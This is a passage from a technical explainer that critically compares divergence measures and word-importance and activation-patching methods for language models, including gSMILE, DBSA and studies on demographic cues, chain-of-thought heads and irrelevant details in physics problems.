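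Even a few log-probabilities are worth using. Chauvin and colleagues tested ways to detect when a provider has changed a model. Comparing the average log-probabilities of the first token gave an AUROC of 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5. Applying MMD to sampled 50-token responses gave an AUROC of 0.67 and cost about a thousand times as much.

Without log-probabilities, a researcher can estimate the probability of each next token by sampling many times and counting how often it appears. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates individual token probabilities this way, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values after one sample and 0.92 after 16. Sampling often misses rare tokens, since a token with a probability of 0.001 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples. If a token appears in one run's samples but not in the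 other's, the estimated KL divergence can be infinite. Sampling is also less efficient than reading the probabilities from a single run, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out.

Counting fails for whole responses, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. If every sampled response is different, TV is 1 and JSD is ln 2, even between two sets of responses to the same prompt. Researchers therefore embed each response and use a measure that accounts for the distances between the embeddings. This works only if the embeddings reflect meaning. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) states this assumption precisely: if people judge two pairs of responses equally similar, the distance between embeddings should be the same within each pair.

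### gSMILE: scoring words with a linear model

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, score each word of a prompt by how much it affects the generated text. Their method adapts SMILE, which explains the predictions of classifiers. SMILE is in turn a variant of LIME, a widely used method that makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. gSMILE works as follows:

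1. Remove or replace words to make many altered versions of the prompt, and generate an output for each.
2. Compute the Wasserstein distance Δ between each of these outputs and the output for the original prompt.
3. Compute the distance δ between each altered prompt and the original, and give the altered prompt a weight of exp(−(δ/σ)²). The closest prompts count most, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
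4. Fit the linear model Δ ≈ θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢzᵢ by minimizing the weighted squared error, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the prompt and 0 if it isn't.

The absolute value of θᵢ measures how important word i is. An important word usually has a negative θᵢ, because keeping the word keeps the output close to the original.

The equations define Δ as a distance between two distributions of outputs, but *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) makes clear that in practice the method compares one text with another. It uses Word Mover's Distance, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two texts' word distributions, with the distance between words measured between their embeddings. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ too, so part of Δ is due to chance. Dehghani's thesis, which appeared online in 2026, repeats the text experiments and extends the method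 to models that edit images from written instructions, using image embeddings instead of word embeddings.

#### Tests on three models

Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on three models that are now old. In the table, the Jaccard index is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one, and R² is the share of the weighted variation in Δ that the linear model accounts for.

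| Test | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with words the researchers marked as important (AUROC) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Overlap of important words before and after a trivial edit (Jaccard index) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of word scores over ten repeats | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| R² with 32 altered prompts | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| R² with 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
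| R² with 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| R² with 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The scores in the first row match people's expectations, such as that "meaning" and "life" matter most in "What is the meaning of life?", but this doesn't show that those words had the largest effect on the output. The trivial edit in the second row was a meaningless symbol added to the end of the prompt. If the two lists are equally long, an index of 0.45 means that they share only 62% of their words.

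Dehghani and colleagues present a correlation of 0.994 between the AUROC and the models' accuracy on general benchmarks as evidence that the scores are faithful to the model. But the correlation is based on three models, two of which have the same AUROC, and a model's general accuracy is weak evidence of whether a word score is right. They also conclude that gSMILE is more stable than LIME, but they tested the stability of gSMILE only. gSMILE took only 5% to 9% longer than LIME, probably because generating the text takes most of the time in both.

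They chose Wasserstein distance because it gave the highest R² for GPT-3.5, 0.71 compared with 0.32 when cosine distance was used for both prompts and outputs. But changing the output distance also changes what the linear model predicts. The higher R² shows that Wasserstein distances were easier to predict, not that they better measure how the text changed.

#### What the linear fit assumes

The linear model assumes that each word contributes a fixed amount, whatever other words are present. Dehghani and colleagues justify this by arguing that if the output changes smoothly with the prompt, its response to small changes is approximately linear. But removing a word may not be a small change, and they acknowledge that minor edits can have disproportionately large effects.

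R² can be high even when the assumption fails. Suppose two words carry the same information, so removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both gives a distance of 1. A linear model fitted to the four possible prompts with equal weights predicts −0.25 with both words present, 0.25 with one and 0.75 with neither. R² is 0.67, even though every prediction is off by 0.25 and one is negative, which is impossible for a distance.

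The R² of about 0.7 in the table may also be partly due to the small number of altered prompts. The fit was much worse with 64 or more, even after correcting for the number of coefficients. The corrected scores imply that the prompt had six words to remove, which allows only 64 combinations. With 256 altered prompts, at least three quarters must repeat a combination, and the linear model predicts the same distance for every repeat even if the outputs differ.

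The prediction errors fell as Dehghani and colleagues added prompts, and they suggest that the approximation became finer. For GPT-3.5, the weighted squared error fell from 0.039 to 0.012, but the published figures imply that the variance of the distances fell faster, from 0.134 to 0.020, so there was less to predict.

### Two samples from the same distribution

Sampling more than one response per prompt lets a researcher separate a word's effect from chance, but the measured distance is too large on average. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the distance between the two answers is 1. A researcher samples ten answers, then ten more to the same prompt. If the first set contains six "yes" answers and the second contains four, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is 0.2, although the true distance is zero.

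Chance differences don't cancel out over many repetitions, because a distance can't be negative. In this example, the average distance is 0.176 with 10 answers per set, 0.089 with 40 and 0.056 with 100.

*The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) explains that the bias grows with the number of dimensions. In one dimension, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In D dimensions, where D is more than 2, the general guarantee is only that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D). With ten dimensions, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many samples. Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, though responses to a single prompt probably vary in far fewer.

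#### Why the bootstrap doesn't remove the bias

Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate a distance's margin of error, repeatedly resampling each set of outputs with replacement and recalculating the distance. This treats any chance difference between the original sets as real. If one set has six "yes" answers out of ten and the other has four, the average bootstrap distance is 0.243, above the observed 0.2.

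The standard bootstrap correction doubles the observed distance and subtracts the bootstrap average, which gives 0.157 here. If both sets had contained five "yes" answers, the observed distance would have been zero and the corrected distance would have been −0.176.

#### Shuffling the pooled samples

Hung recommends a permutation test instead. The researcher pools the two sets of outputs, shuffles them, splits them into groups of the original sizes and measures the distance between them. Repeating this many times shows which distances arise when the prompt makes no difference.

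In the example, the pool contains ten "yes" and ten "no" answers, and random splits have an average distance of 0.172. About 66% of them have a distance of at least 0.2, so the observed distance of 0.2 is no evidence of a difference. If one of the original sets had contained nine "yes" answers and the other only one, the distance would have been 0.8, and only about 0.1% of random splits have a distance that large.

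The groups must keep their original sizes. If the reference sample is instead split into two halves of five answers, the average distance between the halves is 0.246, which is too high a baseline for comparing two sets of ten.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, use random splits to test whether language models can produce random outcomes with specified probabilities. For each of 448 tasks, they compare 100 answers from a model with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution. They split the pooled sample at random 999 times and compute

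Z = (W − μ) / s

where W is the observed distance, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between random splits. In the yes-or-no example, Z is 0.2 for the distance of 0.2 and 4.1 for the distance of 0.8.

An ordinary random number generator that drew from the correct distributions had an average Z of about −0.08, so the correction works as intended. The language models' averages ranged from 1.6 to 59, depending on the model and type of task. The generator's JSD was 0.02 instead of zero because JSD estimates from samples are also biased upwards, and Abaskohi and colleagues didn't correct for this.

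Z grows with the number of samples, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than the size of the difference. The numerator, W − μ, isn't a reliable estimate of the size either. If the true probabilities of "yes" are 0.9 and 0.1, the average distance between samples is almost exactly the true distance of 0.8, so subtracting μ = 0.172 gives an underestimate.

gSMILE includes a similar test, which its developers call a bootstrap. As published, it draws each group separately from the whole pool, so the same embedding can be in both groups. This makes the groups too similar and the p-values too low. For the sets with six and four "yes" answers, the p-value would be 0.35 instead of 0.66. And if the embeddings come from one response per prompt, no amount of shuffling can show how much the model's responses normally vary.

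### Energy distance and ordinary variation

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a method that does sample many responses per prompt. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) works as follows:

1. Replace a word with one of its near neighbours. In practice, Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms, such as "administrator", "officer" and "manager" for "executive".
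2. Sample a set of responses to the original prompt and another to the altered one, and turn each response into an embedding. Their example code samples 40 per prompt.
3. Compute the energy distance between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the pooled responses 500 times to get a p-value.
5. Average the distances and p-values over the synonyms and over every place where the word occurs.

The energy distance is

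E = 2 × mean d(x,y) − mean d(x,x′) − mean d(y,y′)

where x and x′ are responses to the original prompt, y and y′ are responses to the altered prompt, and d is the distance between two embeddings. If the word makes no difference, responses to different prompts are about as far apart as responses to the same prompt, and E is close to zero.

This is the earlier formula for MMD² using the negative of the distance as the similarity, and it gives the same values in the Paris example. Estimates from samples are also biased upwards. With ten "yes" or "no" answers per set, E averages 0.1 when the true value is zero, so the permutation test is needed.

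Rauba and colleagues chose energy distance partly because it can detect changes in more than the average response. But they use cosine distance between embeddings, and the formula then reduces to

E = |x̄ − ȳ|²

where x̄ and ȳ are the average embeddings of the two sets, after scaling every embedding to length one. If a new word makes the responses more varied in a way that leaves this average unchanged, E stays at zero. Using straight-line distance for d would detect the change. The choice made little difference to which words ranked highest in their experiments.

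#### Results

In a contract for AI software, "agreement" and "California" were among the words with the largest effect, while "product" and "governed" had little effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign that the model concentrates on the important terms. Another possible explanation is that "California" has no real synonym, so replacing it changes the contract more than replacing "product" does. Their definition of sensitivity divides the effect by the size of the change to the word, but their algorithm omits this step.

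In a description of a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-ranking words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model's advice is stable, but there may also have been too few responses to detect an effect. The lack of significant effects also makes the ranking of those five words hard to trust. Averaging the p-values adds to the problem, because an average of p-values isn't a p-value. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.6, the average is about 0.4, which hides the one clear effect.

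They also ranked the words of the same medical prompt for seven models and compared the rankings. The rank correlations ran from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. The models may depend on different words, but noise in the rankings would also lower the correlations. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fluctuated when there were few samples and settled as more were added. Ranking the words twice for one model, with fresh responses each time, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

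Larger samples take more computation, however. If a prompt has 50 different words and each is replaced in turn by three synonyms, collecting 40 responses per version already requires about 6,000 responses. With access to the probabilities, a researcher could compare the next-token distributions in 151 runs, one for the original prompt and one for each of the 150 altered prompts.

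## Copying activations between prompts: JSD, KL and logit difference

Changing a word shows whether a prediction depends on that word, but not which parts of the model carry its influence to the output. To find those parts, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs and copy some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, from one run into the other. They then measure how much this changes the prediction, but they disagree about whether to compare whole next-token distributions or only the scores of chosen answers.

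### Three runs and the share of the gap

In the running example, the reference run has "capital" visible and gives Paris a probability of 0.8. The changed run has a mask in that position and gives Paris 0.1. Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered input and record the prediction.
3. Run it on the altered input again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the saved value from the reference run. Everything later in the model then computes with the replaced value.
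4. Compare this patched run's prediction with the other two, and repeat for every part of the model.

The JSD between the reference and changed runs measures the whole effect of hiding "capital". The JSD between the reference and patched runs measures how much of the effect remains. The share of the gap that the patch closes is therefore

share closed = 1 − JSD(reference, patched) / JSD(reference, changed)

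A share of 1 means the patch restored the original prediction exactly, 0 means the prediction is no closer to the original, and a negative share means it has moved further away. The same formula works with KL or TV.

The main alternative is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because softmax divides both by the same total. For Paris and Lyon it is 2.08 in the reference run and −2.08 in the changed run. The recovery ratio is

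recovery = (patched − changed) / (reference − changed)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. Some researchers subtract the logit of the strongest rival, whichever token that is, instead of a fixed wrong answer. This gives the right answer's margin in logits.

The logit of the right answer, measured alone, would be misleading, since only differences between logits affect the probabilities. In one maths problem from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, a patch lowered the target token's logit from 22.61 to 19.05 but raised its probability from 80.6% to 98.8%, because the logits of competing tokens fell further.

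The scores can disagree about the same patch. The table shows three predictions that a patch might produce in the running example.

| Paris, Lyon, Party after the patch | Share closed, JSD | Share closed, KL | Recovery, Paris against Lyon | Recovery, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 73% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 85% | 80% | 160% | 160% |

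In the first row, the patch moves exactly half of the displaced probability back to Paris, but the recovered share is well over half when measured with JSD or KL. For small changes, both grow roughly with the square of the change, so the last part of the gap adds little to either measure. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the JSD, the share is 48%. A share based on JSD is therefore not comparable with a recovery ratio based on logits.

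In the second row, the logit difference shows 50% recovery even though Paris is no more likely than before. The patch only moved probability from Lyon to Party, and the score doesn't include Party. In the third row, the patch makes Paris more likely than it was originally. The logit scores rise above 100%, while JSD and KL count the excess as a remaining gap.

All these ratios become unreliable when the original gap is small. If the logit difference changes by only 0.1 between the reference and changed runs, an accidental shift of 0.2 appears as a 200% recovery.

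### Copying in the opposite direction

Researchers can also copy activations from the changed run into the reference run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this noising and the procedure above denoising. Denoising shows which activations are enough to restore the original prediction, and noising shows which ones are necessary to maintain it.

Noising and denoising can find different components. Suppose two attention heads both carry the information that the text mentions a capital, and either one is enough. Copying either head's activation into the masked run restores the prediction "Paris", so denoising finds both. Noising finds neither, because the untouched head still supplies the information. If the model needs both heads, noising finds both and denoising finds neither.

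Real models can fall between these cases. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which other components made up for about 70% of the lost effect when one was disabled. A small JSD after noising may therefore understate what a component normally does.

Patching also finds only the components that process the difference between the two inputs. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates parts of the model that identify the landmark or recall where it is. Comparing either sentence with its Italian translation locates parts that represent the language. Patching could miss a head that helps the model recognize that the answer should be a place, even if that head is essential in all of these sentences.

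### Early tests of inputs and scores

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on these choices. They altered the input either by replacing a key word with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", or by adding random noise to the word's embedding, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

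One experiment used 145 pairs of prompts to find the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replacement words. Across different numbers of patched layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement words. A researcher using only noise could therefore conclude that recall is much more concentrated in a few layers than the results with replacement words suggest.

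Zhang and Nanda also used a task for which earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". The heads include four "S-inhibition" heads, which help the model avoid repeating "John", and two "negative name movers", which work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", patched one head at a time and averaged the results over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

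| Score | Alteration | S-inhibition heads found, of 4 | Negative name movers found, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right name | Replacement | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of the right name | Noise | 2 | 2 |
| Logit difference | Replacement | 3 | 2 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 3 | 2 |
| KL | Replacement | 3 | 2 |
| KL | Noise | 2 | 2 |

When the input was altered with replacement words, scoring by probability failed to detect one of the heads that work against the right answer. Probability can miss such heads because it cannot fall below zero. If the altered input has already reduced the right answer's probability to 0.01, such a head can lower it by at most another 0.01, whereas the logit difference can keep falling.

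Noise also produced an error in the opposite direction, making a head that helps the model notice the repeated name appear to harm its performance. This error was smaller with the logit difference than with probability and KL. Zhang and Nanda found that noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, which suggests that the model was responding to an out-of-distribution input. They recommend using replacement words and the logit difference. But they don't claim that noise always exaggerates results, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement words gave the more concentrated effect.

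### Finding the layers that respond to demographic cues

Three studies from August 2026 used JSD in this kind of work. In one, Yan and colleagues looked for the layers that carry the influence of demographic cues on film recommendations. JSD suits this question because it covers every title that a cue might make more or less likely, although about 20 tokens accounted for most of it in the strongest cases. A logit difference would not suit it, because there is no single right film and the affected titles vary between conversations.

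They used five models and nine types of cue, with 50 pairs of conversations for each type. At each layer, they copied the activation at the last position of the prompt from the conversation with cues into the neutral one. They then calculated

share = 1 − JSD(patched, cued) / (D + 0.005)

where D is the JSD between the original cued and neutral runs. They raised negative shares to zero before averaging, and ranked the layers by their averages.

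The constant 0.005 prevents division by a number close to zero, but it also gives a patch that does nothing a share above zero. That share is 2% when D is 0.310 and 50% when D is 0.005. Yan and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out the 40% of conversations with the smallest D for each model and cue type. This may not be enough for cues that barely affect the model in any conversation. The constant doesn't change the order of the layers within a conversation, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their shares.

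Raising negative values to zero also inflates the averages. If a layer closes 40% of the gap in half the conversations and widens it by 40% in the rest, its average becomes 20% instead of zero. Yan and colleagues also cap the share at 1 to handle patches that overshoot, but the share can't exceed 1 because JSD is never negative. An overshoot lowers the share, as in the last row of the first table.

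A layer can have a high share without having created the effect, because an activation late in the model already reflects the computation in all the earlier layers. As Yan and colleagues describe the procedure, copying the activation at the final layer would close the whole gap, because everything that determines the next token passes through it. The ranking shows where the effect of the cues is present, which is not necessarily where the model computed what the cues implied.

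To test whether the ten highest-ranking layers matter for the finished recommendations, they measured how much the activations there differed between the two conversations. They compared this difference with the distance between embeddings of the recommended films' plot summaries, which shows how much the recommendations changed. They then compared it with the share of recommended films associated with the group in question, which also shows whether the recommendations changed in the expected direction. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues associated with Asian people in Llama 3 8B. For cues associated with men in Mistral 7B, the correlation was 0.37 with the distance between plots but −0.16 with the share of films associated with men. In that case, a larger difference in activations tended to accompany a larger change in the films, but not a change towards the stereotype. JSD can't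 distinguish a change towards the stereotype from other changes either.

They then took the activations at a few of the highest-ranking layers and removed the average difference caused by a cue. The clearest success was in Mistral conversations with cues about both race and gender, where removing the gender component lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and changed the share of race-associated films by only 0.004. The targeted share fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings, and the other share stayed the same in only three of those.

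### Step-by-step reasoning: JSD with a margin

In the chain-of-thought study, the researchers looked for attention heads that carry information from a model's written reasoning to its answer. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, 32 maths word problems. The prompt led the model to write out its reasoning before "The answer is" in the reference run, and to answer directly in the changed run.

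The two texts have different lengths, so the researchers could not match them position by position. Instead, they copied a head's output at one token of the reasoning to the position where the direct-answer run was about to write its answer. They repeated this for every head and every reasoning token, and averaged the results separately for nouns, verbs, numbers and other parts of speech. Patching a single head had little effect, so they took the three best heads for each part of speech and patched all of them together.

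The average JSD from the reasoning run was 0.3865 nats before patching and 0.2415 after, so the patch closed about 38% of the gap. The margin recovery ratio, which compares the target answer with its strongest rival, averaged only 0.178. The two results are closer than they look, because JSD shares tend to be higher than margin shares for the same patch. Taking square roots of the average JSDs lowers the JSD share to about 21%. The comparison is still rough, since the researchers selected one set of heads by JSD and another by margin.

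Activations from a different maths problem lowered the average JSD to 0.2594, nearly 90% of the improvement that activations from the same problem produced, even though they can't contain the numbers needed for the right answer. Random activations did not produce the same improvement, so just any disturbance probably wouldn't have worked. The researchers conclude that the heads carry reusable support for reasoning. But much of the shift may instead concern the format of the answer, or how confidently the model writes a number, and JSD alone can't distinguish these explanations.

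Choosing heads one at a time also doesn't guarantee a good result when they are patched together. In one subtraction problem, patching all the heads selected by JSD lowered the target token's probability from 23.9% to 2.5% and left the JSD at 0.630 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693. Patching the heads selected by margin raised that probability to 56.4%.

The researchers also set the selected heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy under three kinds of prompt.

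| Heads set to zero | Written reasoning | Direct answer | Equation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Selected by JSD | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Selected by margin | 6.3% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Chosen at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones when the model writes out its reasoning. But they also matter when it only has to solve an equation, so they are not specific to reasoning in words. Choosing heads by JSD or by margin made little difference here. The results differed by 6.3 points, or two problems out of 32, and on average 56% of the heads chosen by either measure were chosen by both.

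### Matching random interventions by JSD

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tests whether language models can tell that someone has altered their activations. A model that reports a change may have detected the specific alteration, or only that something was disrupting its processing. To separate these possibilities, the researchers compare the alteration with a random one, using JSD to set the random one's strength so that the two should be equally disruptive.

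Earlier studies usually gave both alterations the same vector length. But a random direction usually has little to do with the directions the model uses, so a random control of equal length tends to disrupt the model too little. The tests by Yan and colleagues included such a control, which hardly changed the share of stereotyped films.

The introspection study instead adjusts the strength of the random alteration until its average JSD from the unaltered run matches that of the real alteration. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the two averages were 0.231 and 0.234. For Mistral 7B, the random control's average JSD was 0.080, about 40% higher than the real alteration's 0.057. The other six models had random controls of a fixed length, so only one of the eight models has a properly matched control.

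A perfect match means only that the two alterations have the same average JSD. One could change the prediction from "Paris" to "Lyon" and the other from "Paris" to "Party", with a JSD of 0.310 nats in both cases. Or one could have a moderate effect on every prompt while the other has a large effect on a few. Comparing the spread of JSD values and the tokens that gained probability would reveal such differences.

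The imperfect controls matter less here because matched controls are mainly needed to interpret a positive result, and none of the models could reliably tell altered runs from unaltered ones. Over 11,216 pairs from the two models with adjusted controls, the AUROC was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Information about the alteration was still present inside the models, since a simple classifier that read the activations detected it with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Qwen's yes-or-no answer never varied, but its stated confidence differed between altered and unaltered runs, with an AUROC of 0.647.

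#### Why weak interventions can seem to have no effect

The introspection study also varies the strength of the alteration. If a model could still report an alteration as the JSD approached zero, strange output alone could not explain the report. But the JSD can be small even when the prediction changes noticeably. When Paris falls from 0.8 to 0.73 and Lyon gains the difference, the prediction has moved 10% of the way to the masked run's distribution. TV is then 10% of the value it reaches at that distribution, while JSD is 1.7% of its corresponding value and KL is 1.4%.

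A graph of JSD or KL against the strength of an intervention can therefore start almost flat even when the probabilities change at a steady rate. This matters for research on activation plateaus, regions where small changes to a model's activations seem to have little effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) studied these plateaus by moving an early activation in 100 small steps. It measured the straight-line distance between activations after the final layer because graphs of KL "tend to obscure the structure of activation plateaus". A flat start in a KL graph may come partly from the formula rather than from any resistance to noise in the model. The straight-line distance avoids this problem, but it can also include changes in the final activations that hardly affect the next token.

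### Whole distributions and single answers

The argument for comparing whole distributions is that researchers often don't know in advance which tokens an intervention will affect. Yan and colleagues could not have listed every film title that mattered. Researchers who use JSD to find the heads that carry information from a retrieved sentence have the same problem, because the answer may contain many different tokens.

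JSD doesn't show whether a change improved or damaged a prediction, which is the usual objection to it. Patching partly removes this objection, since a patch moves the prediction either towards the reference run or away from it. But this direction is useful only if the reference prediction is good. In the chain-of-thought study, the run with written reasoning answered 11 of the 32 problems incorrectly. In one of these, the direct answer was also wrong, and patching brought the prediction within 0.0021 nats of the reasoning run, which is an almost perfect recovery as measured by JSD.

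A score based on the correct answer avoids this problem, as does measuring how far the model's prediction moves towards a target answer when a claim is added to the context. *Confidence Without Cause* uses the correct answer's log-probability to test whether irrelevant details affect a model's answers to physics problems. Each problem has four versions, and a computer algebra program checks that they all have the same answer. The main score is the largest drop in that log-probability from the first version to any other.

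In one problem, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s, and the text also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct energy, 36 joules, for all four floor areas. But the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest area and the largest, which made it 36% as likely. Counting changed answers would have missed this drop. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, irrelevant details affected Qwen on half of the 140 problems in the main test and Llama 3.1 8B on 22.9%.

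The researchers chose log-probability because it doesn't depend on random sampling or on whether a program can read the model's written answer. It also distinguishes increases from decreases, so a detail that only makes the model more confident of the right answer doesn't count as harmful. They report no results for their JSD-based score, so the study doesn't show whether JSD would have identified the same problems.

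A drop in the correct answer's log-probability doesn't show which other outputs became more likely. The largest drops occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the correct one. In a problem with a correct torque of 6.928 newton metres, an irrelevant torque of 6.9 lowered the log-probability by 10.03 nats. The model may have copied the irrelevant number, or it may have become unsure of the later digits. The next-token distribution after "6.9" would help distinguish these explanations.

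The score also depends on the exact wording of the answer. In the five main-test problems that restated a quantity in equivalent units, such as 200 watts as 0.2 kilowatts, the average drop was 9.02 nats. Part of this drop could come from the model being more likely to write the same answer in a different unit, which would not be a physics error.

The researchers then disabled four attention heads in Qwen on 20 problems where the irrelevant number had a strong effect. They divided the reduction in the log-probability drop by the original drop, so a ratio of 1 means that the drop disappeared. The average ratio was 1.870, compared with 0.021 for random changes of the same size. The intervention overshot, and on average the model became more confident of the correct answer with the irrelevant number than in the original version. Capping each ratio at 1 lowers the average to 0.969, which makes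 the repair look nearly perfect. JSD between the two versions would not fall to zero, because the irrelevant number still affects the prediction, only in the opposite direction.
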